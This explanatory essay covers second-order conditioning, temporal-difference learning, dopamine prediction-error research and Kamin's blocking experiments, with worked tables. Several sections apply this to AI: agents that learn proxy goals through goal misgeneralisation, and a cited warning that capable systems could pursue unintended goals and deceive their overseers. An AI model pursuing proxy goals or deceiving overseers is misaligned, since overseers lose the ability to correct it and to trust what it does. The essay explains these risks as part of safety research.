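# Higher-order conditioning and the unintended cues that learning systems come to value

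## Reward, value and the question of what gets valued

In higher-order conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a signal that has never been paired with food, pain or anything else that matters to it directly, but only with another signal it had already learned to respond to. Russian physiologists described the effect in dogs in the early twentieth century. A close mathematical relative of it drives much of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial and error, using a numerical score that marks its successes. This kind of learning can lead an animal or a program to value something that has no worth of its own, which whoever set up the training may not have intended.

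A dog enjoys the running and smells of a walk without any training. But a puppy at first ignores the rattle of the lead coming off its hook. After a few weeks of daily evening walks, it leaps up at the sound, even when its owner is only moving the lead to tidy the hall.

The walk is the reward here. Reward is a signal that training treats as good or bad in itself, so punishment counts as negative reward. Biology determines what is rewarding for a dog, and a designer determines it for a machine. The rattle has value, which is a learned prediction of future reward. Situations, plans and cues can all have value. A cue is any stimulus or internal concept that can come to predict reward. A goal is an outcome that a learner steers its behaviour towards, trying another route when the usual one fails. Some dogs fetch the lead and drop it at their owner's feet. As long as the lead always brings the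 walk, nobody can tell by watching whether such a dog wants the lead or the walk.

### Pavlov's procedure

*Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) described the classic way of studying such cues. Pavlov moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek or chin so that an observer could collect the saliva and count the drops. The experimenter then sounded a metronome and fed the dog immediately after. After several repetitions, the metronome alone made the dog salivate. Saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also licked its lips and turned to the place where the food usually appeared.

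Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because the dog responds to it without learning. The metronome is the conditioned stimulus, a cue whose effect depends on the conditions of training. Samuel Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* lists other examples: animals learn to freeze at a tone that precedes a shock, blink at a light that precedes a puff of air, and avoid a taste that precedes nausea.

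Animals have to learn some responses that seem innate. Pavlov's colleague Zitovich raised puppies on only milk for their first months and then showed them bread and meat. The puppies did not salivate at the sight or smell of these foods until they had eaten them several times. So even the sight of meat is a learned cue for a dog, and the inborn response begins when food touches its mouth.

The dog seems to learn a prediction, not just a link between things that happen at about the same time. Another colleague, Krestovnikov, put acid into a dog's mouth and let it smell vanillin 5 to 10 seconds later. He did this 427 times and the vanillin never became a cue. When he reversed the order, with a different odour, 20 pairings were enough. A buzzer gives a cleaner comparison because the stimulus stayed the same. It had no effect in 374 pairings when it sounded after the food, but it worked after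 one pairing when it sounded before. A stimulus that comes after the food can't help the dog predict it. Gershman adds that when experimenters randomise the timing of the two stimuli, so that neither predicts the other, repetition alone does not build up the response.

Almost any stimulus can become a cue for reward if it comes before the reward. Eroféeva, also in Pavlov's laboratory, turned a strong electric current on the skin into a signal for food. Her dog smacked its lips and salivated at the shock and made no move to defend itself. The same treatment failed when the current went through skin lying directly over bone, which Pavlov attributed to the greater danger of injury to bone. A warm touch at 45°C could become a food cue, but one at 38 or 39°C, barely above the dog's own skin temperature, could not. The learner's own makeup therefore limits which cues can work, though the range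 is still very wide.

Pavlov complained that stray stimuli disturbed his measurements. At first he thought it was enough to leave the experimenter alone in the room with the dog, but the dog reacted to the experimenter's breathing, posture and blinking. Moving the experimenter outside did not help much, because footsteps, street cries and passing shadows still reached the animal. Eventually a Moscow businessman paid for a special building in Petrograd, with soundproof rooms and an isolating trench around it. Since nearly any stimulus can become a cue, a dog might also have learned from any of these disturbances.

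### Learning from rare and late reward

Pavlov's dogs got their food within seconds, but much of what an animal or a machine has to learn is rewarded far later. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with cooking. A cook completes a whole recipe before tasting the dish, and if the dish is bad, has to work out which step was at fault. This is the problem of credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier cues, actions or thoughts should gain or lose value because of a later reward.

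A chess program that receives reward only for winning faces the same problem over perhaps forty moves. It could credit every move of a won game and blame every move of a lost one, and over enough games good moves would earn more credit than bad ones. But a single result carries very little information about any one move, and the program would credit its blunders whenever it won despite them.

The usual remedy is to use predictions in place of the reward. Suppose the program estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning after move 20. Two moves later it has captured a bishop, and because an extra bishop led to victory in most of its earlier games, it now estimates 80 per cent. No reward has arrived yet, but the new estimate is some evidence that 50 was too low, so the program can immediately move the earlier estimate part of the way towards 80. The gap of 30 points is a prediction error, the difference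 between what a learner predicted and either what then happened or its new prediction. A learner improves its predictions by raising the earlier estimate when the error is positive and lowering it when the error is negative.

Training a prediction on a later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping. Methods that learn value this way are called temporal-difference (TD) learning. They make late reward manageable because the system can learn from every step of the game. They also let one cue acquire value from another. The bishop acquired its value from wins, and the position on move 20 acquires value from the bishop. Similarly, the rattle of the lead gets its value from the walk, and the sound of a laptop closing at six o'clock may get some of its value from the rattle. Psychologists isolate this last step by leaving out the reward while they pair the new cue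 with the old one, and animals still come to respond to the new cue. The animals treat the old cue, in Gershman's description, as a kind of proxy for future reinforcement.

If the 80 per cent estimate was wrong, bootstrapping from it has just made a sound estimate worse, and the error can spread backwards to whatever usually comes before. Gershman notes that the basic TD algorithm still converges on the correct values when the learner has enough experience. That condition is hard to meet for a system that has to act in situations it has rarely or never met.

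### The actor, the critic and the features

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which proposes actions, and a critic, or value predictor, which scores the situation each action leads to. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action if the score rises afterwards, and less likely if it falls. Between rewards, changes in the score are the only feedback the actor gets. The actor therefore learns to bring about whatever the critic has come to value, whether or not reward eventually follows.

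The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies this picture to a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes learning that changes what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a person believes from learning in the critic, which changes what they want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire.

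A critic receives a description of the world, and each component of that description is a feature. In the simplest case, a feature is 1 when some cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The critic keeps a weight for each feature, and its prediction is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. The features of a large neural network are far harder to list because the network forms most of them itself during training, but the simple case is enough to show the source of the problem.

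Gershman asks readers to imagine a barista with two customers, A and B, who each regularly tip a dollar. One morning they come in together, and the barista expects two dollars but gets one. The prediction error is minus one dollar, so the barista will expect less in future. But the error is a single number, and the barista can't tell from it which customer held back. A simple learner lowers its prediction for both customers because both were present.

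### Which features gain the value?

The barista's difficulty is general. If several features accompany reward throughout a system's training, which will the value predictor come to value, and will they be the ones the designer intended?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay described a program whose reward function gives reward whenever somebody gets hurt, and an overseer who injures a person each time the program solves a sudoku. The program would probably come to anticipate reward as it got close to finishing a puzzle, with a little anticipation for each completed row or column. Although sudoku has nothing to do with injury, the commenter pointed out that this anticipation is accurate, because finished puzzles do precede reward in that environment.

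Byrnes had already answered the commenter's broader claim, that learned signals make a system's character depend heavily on its upbringing. He agreed that an agent's goals depend on its training environment as well as its reward function. But he held that learned cues generally reflect some regularity in the surroundings, as the smell of cheese reflects the cheese, and that a mouse soon unlearns a cue when the regularity ends. He therefore thinks a learner's current surroundings matter far more than those it grew up in. The disagreement depends largely on whether the system keeps learning. Byrnes expects the systems he worries about to keep learning throughout their use. If a designer freezes the critic when training ends, no later disappointment can correct it. Even a critic that keeps learning has nothing to unlearn until the sudoku and the injuries stop occurring together, and by then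 the system may already have acted on the wrong one.

Training alone may not determine what a system comes to value, and simple arithmetic shows why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. Suppose an imaginary critic has two features for this task, one for the coin and one for the place, and the reward is 1. Each row of the table is a different set of weights the critic might learn.

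| Weight on the coin | Weight on the place | Prediction in training: coin in its usual place | Prediction at the usual place, coin gone | Prediction at the coin, lying elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three critics predict the training reward perfectly, so their prediction errors are zero and further training of the same kind will not change them. Which one a designer gets depends on factors such as the learning rule, the order of events and how readily the learner picks up each feature. When the researchers moved the coin, their agent ignored it and went to where the coin used to be. An actor trained by the second critic would do the same, but behaviour alone cannot show that a critic was responsible, because the actor might have picked up the habit by itself.

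The place had become a proxy goal, something a system pursues because it went with reward in training, though the designer did not want it pursued for itself. A proxy goal can also start out as a sensible means to an end. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which agents trained in a setting with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In a new setting with more keys than chests, the agents still collected every key, even though only half were useful.

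The reward did not have to be wrong for this to happen in either experiment. Researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from the more familiar case in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. Checking the reward function for errors would not have revealed the failure, and neither would watching the agent in training, because going to the place and going to the coin were the same act there.

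An agent with a proxy goal does not necessarily break down when its surroundings change. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning sometimes produces agents whose behaviour stays coherent and goal-directed in environments they never met in training, so an operator looking for confusion or clumsiness might see neither. An agent that misjudges the value of a coin in a video game loses a few points, but the harm grows with the system's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that more capable systems could pursue unintended goals more effectively and systematically deceive the people overseeing them.

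## Second-order conditioning and the learning rule that produces it

The agent in the coin experiment came to favour a place that had always been paired with the reward. A cue can also gain value by being paired with another cue that already predicts reward. Pavlov reported an experiment by his colleague Frolov on a dog that already salivated to a metronome because food had often followed it. Frolov held a black square in front of the dog for 10 seconds, waited 15 more, and then ran the metronome for half a minute without giving any food. At first the square had no effect on the dog's salivation. The tenth time Frolov showed it, the dog produced five and a half drops of saliva in the 25 seconds before the metronome started.

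This is second-order conditioning, the simplest form of higher-order conditioning. The metronome is the first-order cue and the square the second-order cue.

Pavlov's laboratory never managed a third step with food, in which the square would have passed value to another cue, but it did with electric shock. Foursikov taught a dog that a touch on its hind paw signalled a shock to its front paw, then that the sound of bubbling water signalled the touch, and finally that a tone signalled the sound of the water. The dog's defensive reaction came later and was weaker at each step, and all attempts to add a fourth cue failed. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning* quotes Pavlov's remark that even second-order responses were "in most cases very weak", and adds that they varied considerably in size and duration. Later experimenters have nevertheless obtained second-order responses with food, fear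 and sexual behaviour.

### What the control groups rule out

A rat that responds to a click after this training may have learned nothing from the cue that followed the click. Clicks may excite rats even without training, or a rat that has recently eaten in a box may respond to any new event there. Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla trained three groups of rats in 1975 to address these possibilities. *SSCC TD* (Mondragón, Gray and colleagues, 2014) describes the design, in which each food delivery was two pellets.

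| Group | First phase | Second phase, without food |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, then paired | 84 lights, each with food | 16 clicks, each followed by the light |
| Paired, then unpaired | 84 lights, each with food | 16 clicks and 16 lights at separate times |
| Unpaired, then paired | 84 lights and 84 food deliveries at separate times | 16 clicks, each followed by the light |

During the second phase, responding to the click grew in the first group compared with the other two. The second group's light had value, but that group had no reason to connect the click with it, while the third group could connect the click with a light that had no value. So the click gained value only when it was connected with the light and the light itself had value.

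Fear experiments need more care, because the first cue may be unpleasant from the start. Szakmary (1979), in *Second-order conditioning of the conditioned emotional response*, worked with 80 rats that pressed a bar for food in the dark and slowed down when frightened. The score for each cue was the rate of pressing during the cue divided by the sum of that rate and the rate in the minute before. A score of 0.5 meant that the cue had no effect, and 0 meant that the rat stopped pressing. Before any training, a flashing light scored 0.14, while a tone or a noise scored about 0.40. If rats already dislike the light, a noise that precedes it might frighten them by ordinary conditioning, with the light serving as the punishment.

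Szakmary gave 24 of the rats pairings of light and shock, followed by eight pairings of noise and light over two days. Four smaller groups served as controls. One received the light and the shock at separate times before the noise-light pairings. Another had the same treatment, except that a tone signaled each shock, in case unsignaled shocks disturbed later learning. A third received neither light nor shock in the first phase. The last had the light-shock pairings but then received the noise and the light at separate times.

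On the first day of the second phase, rats that heard the noise before the light pressed slightly more slowly during the noise than rats that received the two separately, whether or not the light had ever preceded a shock. On the second day, only the fully trained rats slowed further, while the controls pressed faster than usual during the noise. The light's own unpleasantness had a small and brief effect, and the fear that remained came from what the rats had learned about the light.

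Second-order conditioning appeals to psychologists because it lets them study learning with a reinforcer they created themselves. Rescorla argued in a later book, *Pavlovian Second-Order Conditioning*, that it allows researchers to investigate questions about associations that otherwise seem intractable.

### The temporal-difference rule

The learning rule that Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 predicts the opposite of second-order conditioning. Under this rule, an animal compares the reward on each trial with the total value of all the cues present, then adjusts the value of each cue by a share of the difference. Suppose that a tone has value 1 after food training, and a light now comes before it without food. The total prediction is 1 and the reward is 0, so the error is minus 1 and both cues lose value. The light started at zero, so its value becomes negative. In Holland and Rescorla's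 rats, the second-order cue gained value instead. Mondragón and colleagues mention treating a trained cue as a reward as a possible fix, but the rule itself has no mechanism for passing value along a sequence of cues.

Temporal-difference learning has one. It breaks the trial into moments and compares each prediction with the next:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V(now) is the value the learner currently assigns to the present situation, V(next) is the value it currently assigns to the situation that follows, and r is any reward that arrives between the two. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 at the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that. The prediction error is δ (delta). In the second line, the arrow means that the learner replaces the old value with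 the new one. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once, so with α at 0.5 it corrects half.

When a critic sums the weights of several features, the rule adds αδ to the weight of each feature present, so the barista came to expect less from both customers.

Second-order conditioning works because δ can be positive even when r is zero. A light the animal has never seen has no value, so V(now) is 0. If a tone worth 1 follows it, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9, which is large and positive even though the animal has received no food.

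### Four trials with a light and a tone

The learner in the table initially values the tone at 1 and the light at 0. On each trial the light comes on, the tone replaces it, and then the tone ends without food. The situation after the tone has a value of 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Light's value afterwards | Error when the tone ends without food | Tone's value afterwards |
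|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0 | 0.45 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.225 | 0.34 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.125 − 0.3375 = −0.225 | 0.23 | 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 | 0.06 |

The light gains nearly half the tone's original value in a single trial. But no food follows the tone on that trial, so the tone loses half its value. By the second trial the tone is worth 0.5, which after discounting equals what the light already predicts. On later trials the tone is worth less than the light predicts, so the light loses value each time.

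That is why second-order value is transient when the reward never returns. The experimenter has to leave out the food to show that the light's value came from the tone, but without food the tone loses its value. How long the effect lasts depends on the learning rate. After n trials the light's value is γαn(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. For the learner in the table, this peaks on the first two trials. For a slower learner, with α = 0.1, it peaks at about 0.35 on the ninth and tenth trials. An experimenter who tests too early or too late would see little of the effect.

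The formula also implies that, from the second trial on, the light has a higher value than the tone that gave it its value (0.45 against 0.25 after the second trial). The light's losses lag behind because its value falls only after the tone's has fallen. Animals can show a more extreme version, since their response to a second-order cue often survives when experimenters extinguish the response to the first-order one.

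Mondragón and colleagues simulated Holland and Rescorla's whole experiment with a more elaborate TD model, using a discount factor of 0.97. The simulated response to the click grew in the fully paired group relative to the two control groups, as it had in the rats. They chose the learning rate to match how fast the rats learned, so the simulation's learning speed isn't evidence for the model. The ordering of the groups is better evidence, because the plain Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce it.

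### When the food comes back

The light's value lasts if something keeps restoring the tone's. Suppose the experimenter alternates two kinds of trial. In the first, the light comes before the tone and there is no food. In the second, the tone comes alone and food follows. The tone loses half its value on each unrewarded trial and regains it on the next, so its value swings between one third and two thirds. The tone's value is always two thirds when the light appears, so the light's value climbs to 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6 and stays there for as long as the schedule continues.

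Experimenters use schedules like this. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats spent 12 days learning that food followed one pattern of light but not another. Each of the next three sessions mixed eight second-order trials, in which a sound came before one of the lights, with eight "reminder" trials, in which the lights had their usual outcomes. Foursikov also kept his dog's chain of defensive reflexes going for over a year by reinforcing them.

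A value of 0.6 for the light is wrong, because food never follows on trials with the light. The error persists because the learner represents the tone the same way whether or not the light came first. It learns a positive average value for the tone and applies it even on light trials, when no food follows the tone.

A learner with a better description of the trials would notice that the light signals no food. In the simplest case, the light stays on while the tone plays, so both features are present when the food fails to come. Their weights are 1 for the tone and 0 for the light, so the prediction is 1, and the error of −1 lowers each weight by 0.5, leaving the light at −0.5. On the next trial the tone plays alone and food follows. The tone's weight rises to 0.75, but the light's weight doesn't change because the light is absent. If the experimenter keeps alternating these two kinds of trial,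 the tone's weight approaches 1 and the light's approaches −1. Together they correctly predict no food, and the light has become a signal that food will not come. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned inhibitor.

So the same two cues and the same missing food can give the light a positive or a negative value, depending on whether the learner still registers the light when the food fails to arrive. Pavlov insisted that the experimenter remove the new cue at least ten seconds before the old one began, or longer if the new cue was strong. He warned that a shorter gap led to a quite different result, which he took up in his later lecture on conditioned inhibition. A lingering trace of the light would explain his rule, because a long enough gap lets the trace fade before the learner discovers that there is no food.

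### Dopamine neurons and the prediction error

The TD rule came from computer science, and it could predict a rat's behavior without the rat's brain computing it. The best evidence that brains do something similar comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release over wide areas of the brain. Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys while the monkeys received small amounts of food or liquid, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the neurons' firing closely resembled δ.

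Schultz (2010) reviews these recordings in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. When a monkey receives juice it did not expect, 75 to 80 per cent of its dopamine neurons fire a burst within a tenth of a second. In the equation, δ is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1. Once a cue reliably announces the juice, the neurons no longer respond to the juice, for which δ is 1 − 1, or 0. They fire at the cue instead, where δ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is −1, and the neurons fall quiet when it was due. If the juice is late, their firing dips at the usual time and they fire a burst when it arrives.

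The neurons also respond correctly to a conditioned inhibitor. When Schultz's group taught monkeys that an added stimulus cancelled the usual reward, the missing reward no longer caused a dip, and an unexpected reward after that stimulus caused a strong burst. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps and rewards, in which dopamine responses closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of that sum.

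These findings are correlational, but *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments that interfered with the signal. In one of them, rats learned that each of two cues announced one food pellet. The experimenters then presented both cues together with two pellets, as the rats should have expected, but briefly silenced the dopamine neurons as the food arrived. Afterwards the rats responded less to either cue, as though they had received less food than expected. Other experimenters stimulated the neurons during a fully expected reward, which caused rats to learn about a cue they would normally have ignored.

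Both of those interventions came at the time of the reward, but second-order conditioning depends on the burst at the cue. That burst is harder to interpret because the prediction error for an unannounced cue, γV(next) − 0, is the cue's own discounted value. A neuron encoding the cue's value would therefore look the same as one encoding the prediction error.

*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reviews a 2020 experiment on 16 rats whose dopamine neurons carried a protein that let a laser silence the neurons (optogenetics). The rats first learned that a light signaled food. The experimenters then played one of two new sounds before the light and gave no food. On trials with the first sound, the laser silenced the neurons for two and a half seconds, starting half a second before the light came on. For comparison, on trials with the second sound, the rats received the same laser pulse two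 or three minutes after the light had gone off. When the experimenters later played the sounds alone, the rats spent less time at the food port during the first sound than during the second. A control group without the protein responded to both sounds.

This result shows that rats need the burst at the light to learn about the sound. It doesn't show whether the burst carries the prediction error or the light's value as a predictor of food, because removing either would have prevented the learning. The experimenters therefore tested the same rats for blocking, in which an established cue prevents learning about a new cue presented with it because the established cue already predicts the reward. If the burst had carried the light's prediction, silencing it would have made the food surprising again, and the rats would have learned about the new sound. They learned no more about that sound than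 about a second blocked sound for which the burst was left intact. The rats therefore needed the burst to learn about a new cue but not to use the light's prediction of food, as the TD equation requires.

The effect was modest, with a difference between the two second-order sounds of p = 0.03 in 16 rats, although a separate group that skipped the blocking test gave the same result. The experiment also leaves open what the rats learn from the burst. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) disputes the idea that a burst adds an event's surplus value to the cues before it, based partly on evidence from sensory preconditioning, where neither cue has any value when the animal learns to connect them. The rats may have learned that the sound leads to the light and inferred the sound's value later. This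 is a serious gap in the TD account, because its error is a single number that can update only value.

### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) poses a more radical challenge to TD learning. In TD learning, the animal predicts at every cue what will follow and corrects its prediction when it is wrong. Jeong and colleagues propose that animals mostly work backwards from rewards. Because cues are common and rewards are rare, it may be easier to wait for a reward and then search recent memory for what came before it more often than expected by chance.

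The two directions can give very different numbers. Imagine 100 tones and 10 deliveries of food, each of which follows a tone. The forward probability, that food follows a tone, is 10 per cent, while the backward probability, that a tone preceded the food, is 100 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the forward probability equals the backward probability multiplied by the rate of food and divided by the rate of tones, here 1 × 10/100. On this account the brain stores the backward probability and calculates the forward one when it has to act. Dopamine signals an event whose cause is worth finding. Food is such an event from birth, and a cue becomes one when the animal learns that it leads to food.

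Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two theories predicted different results. They used mice with a fluorescent sensor for dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where support for the prediction-error account had been strongest. In the simplest test, the mice received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that box. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slow to learn that sugar is good.

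In another test, the experimenters trained a cue with sugar and then withheld the sugar. The mice stopped licking at the cue, but the cue kept triggering dopamine release long after. Under the TD calculation above, the cue's dopamine burst should have shrunk as the cue lost value. On the backward account, the burst should persist, because the link from sugar to cue changes only when sugar arrives.

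Three of the tests concerned how value passes from later events to earlier ones. In training with one cue, the team looked for a dopamine response that moved gradually back from the reward to the cue, but did not find one. This is weaker evidence against TD learning than it may seem. Schultz had already written in 2010 that the response does not travel back through the interval, and that several versions of the TD model reproduce a direct jump. These include versions with a fading memory that lets one error update several earlier moments at once.

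The other two tests used a chain in which a first cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. In the basic TD rule, the second cue must gain value before it can pass any on, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the first rewarded trial raises the second cue's value to 0.5 and leaves the first cue's at 0. The dopamine responses to the two cues instead rose together and diverged only later, though a fading memory might also explain this. In the last test, the experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the sugar. Their TD model predicted that these mice would learn nothing and that the first cue would produce a dip in dopamine. All of the mice learned, and the first cue produced a dopamine burst in every one.

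Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are limited. A TD model has to divide time into separate situations, and a theorist who may choose any division can fit almost any data. The results therefore count against TD learning only with the usual divisions.

### The argument since 2022

Defenders of the prediction error have since produced supporting evidence. If no reward arrives and there is no discounting, δ reduces to V(next) − V(now), the change in value from one moment to the next. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that dopamine neurons produced TD error signals when experimenters conditioned mice with artificial stimulation of the lateral nucleus accumbens. This suggests that the wiring between the lateral nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons carries out the subtraction. That would give the theory the physical mechanism it had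 lacked, although the circuit may not drive all learning.

Qian and colleagues tested the backward account directly. They weakened the link between a cue and its reward by adding extra rewards, which either came unannounced or followed a second cue. Both kinds reduce the share of rewards that the original cue preceded, so a learner that only looks back should treat them alike. However, the unannounced rewards weakened the response to the original cue more. The TD equation explains this difference because unannounced rewards give value to the waiting period before the cue, so the cue's arrival is less of an improvement.

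Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) that the mice had probably come to treat the two cues as partly the same, citing how quickly Qian's animals learned the second cue. If so, a reward after the second cue would have helped preserve the memory of the first. The reply is plausible, but it adds an assumption that the 2022 theory did not make.

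Their own new experiments provide stronger evidence. Mice learned that sugar followed each of two tones half the time. The experimenters then played one group the first tone without sugar until the mice ignored it. They did the same with a second group, but these mice also kept hearing the second tone and getting its sugar between those trials. After a further phase without any sugar, the experimenters restored the original pairings. The first group began licking in response to the first tone again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had originally, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned. Rewards that arrived without the first tone appeared to have erased the memory of its link to sugar.

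Silencing the dopamine neurons at those rewards protected the memory. In another group, giving sugar with the second tone erased the memory of the first tone, even though the sugar began only after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone. A simple TD rule cannot explain this, because it changes a cue's value only when the cue has just occurred. More flexible prediction-error models, in which an animal infers hidden contexts and keeps separate values for each, explain some of these results. One from 2007 reproduced the difference between the first two groups, but none of the models that Jeong and colleagues tried could explain all the results.

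They also cite a finding by Burwell and colleagues about the dopamine dip that accompanies a missing reward. In the light and tone calculation, the errors of −1 and −0.5 at the end of the tone lower the tone's value. Removing the dip should slow this decline, but in Burwell's animals the decline sped up. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which silencing dopamine neurons at the time of food weakened a cue.

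Some of the conflict may come from treating behaviour as a direct measure of value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) finds that when experimenters degrade the link between cue and reward, the licking of mice follows the dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's value. A mouse may therefore lick less because the cue is less surprising, even though its value has not fallen. If that holds in general, the many experiments on both sides that infer value from licking should be re-examined.

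Time is another difficulty. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that dopamine rose gradually towards a reward only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) takes a third position, that learning depends on how much a cue raises the rate of reward above the session average. On this view, an animal learns nothing from a tone that leaves the rate unchanged, however often food follows it.

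### Where the theories part over second-order cues

Both main theories predict second-order conditioning. In a TD learner, the tone causes a positive error, and the learner credits part of it to the light that came before. In a learner that looks back, the tone has become an event worth explaining, so the learner searches for what preceded it and finds the light. Both theories also predict that silencing dopamine at the start of the tone will prevent the learning, as it did in the 16 rats. Jeong and colleagues count that experiment as support for their own account, and the result is consistent with it. The result rules out the idea that the dopamine burst signals the cue's value, but it doesn't show whether the burst is an error or a signal to search for causes.

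The theories make different predictions about a tone that is no longer followed by food. Under the basic TD rule, once the tone has lost its value, a new light that comes before it should gain none. If the tone still produces dopamine, as the 2022 results in mice suggest, a backward learner could keep connecting new cues to it, though it might show no sign of this until food returned and the tone became worth acting on again. The predictions should also differ when free food arrives without the tone. A TD learner's stored value for the tone would stay the same, whereas a backward learner would reduce the tone's value and, as a result, the light's. The 2022 and 2026 experiments used cues that had themselves come before a reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about these predictions.

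Current evidence favours some role for dopamine as a teaching signal, at cues as well as at rewards, but the plain TD equation looks too simple to fully describe what the brain does. With an artificial system, a programmer who builds a TD critic knows that it follows the rule. Whatever their neurons were computing, Holland and Rescorla's rats showed that a cue can gain value without ever being paired with reward, since the click had never come with food and needed only 16 pairings with a light that had.

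## Competition between cues that are present together

Holland and Rescorla's rats heard the click by itself before the light came on, so no other new cue could take a share of the light's value. Most rewards follow several cues. The puppy's walk follows the rattle of the lead, the sight of the owner's coat, the sight of the owner's boots and the end of the evening news. If the puppy learned to expect a whole walk from each cue, together they would predict four walks. Instead, the cues compete for value, and a cue can gain almost none even though the reward has followed it every time.

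### Kamin's blocking experiment

The best-known demonstration is in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, by the psychologist Leon Kamin (1967). Hungry rats pressed a bar for food in a dark chamber. Four times a day, a loud noise, an overhead light, or both together came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Kamin measured fear with the score that Szakmary later used, which runs from 0.5 for no fear down to 0 for the most fear. After training, he turned on the light alone.

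| Group | Training, with a shock after every trial | Score for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compound only | 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| Noise first | 16 of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | 0.45 |
| Noise afterwards | 8 of noise and light together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| Noise only | 24 of noise | 0.44 |

Rats that received the noise and the light together from the start became very afraid of the light. The noise-first rats had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but they feared the light no more than rats that had never received a shock with it. Experience of the noise cannot explain this by itself, because the noise-afterwards rats had the same trials in a different order and showed more fear of the light, even though they had last seen it four days earlier.

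This effect is called blocking. In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin swapped the two cues and found that earlier training with the light blocked the noise. With the noise trained first again, tripling the number of compound trials to 24 did not weaken the block, and the score for the light was still 0.45. But when he gave only four noise trials beforehand, too few for the rats to learn fully about the noise, the score was 0.26, about halfway between a complete block and none.

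Kamin's rats noticed when the light was first added to the noise, and became slightly less afraid. Across 153 rats, the median score rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial, before the shock on that trial could have taught them anything. This ruled out Kamin's first explanation, that the noise held the rats' attention so firmly that they never noticed the light. When Kamin left out the shock on compound trials, rats started treating the compound as safer than the noise after a single such trial.

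So the rats saw the light and could learn from it quickly when it signalled something new, but in the blocking experiment the noise already predicted the shock. Kamin checked this explanation by making the shock four times stronger when he added the light. The score for the light fell to 0.14, which meant the rats had learned to fear it. Rats that received the strong shock throughout scored 0.36, so the increase in the shock mattered more than its strength. He concluded that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome is surprising.

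### One error for all the cues

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which failed on second-order conditioning, turns surprise into arithmetic:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(r − ΣV)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in the value of cue i on one trial, and αᵢ is its learning rate, which represents the cue's salience. A bright light has a higher rate than a dim one. The reward is r, and ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The published rule also has a second learning rate for the reward, which is constant in the examples here. *How common is a common error term* (Todd and Holmes, 2022) identifies the sum as the feature that set this rule apart from its predecessors. Earlier rules compared the reward with each cue's own value, so any cue that accompanied reward often enough would end up fully valued.

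Suppose a tone is already worth 1, the reward is 1, and an experimenter adds a light worth 0. The cues' values sum to 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. The light's value changes by its learning rate times zero, so it stays at 0 regardless of the number of trials or the brightness of the light.

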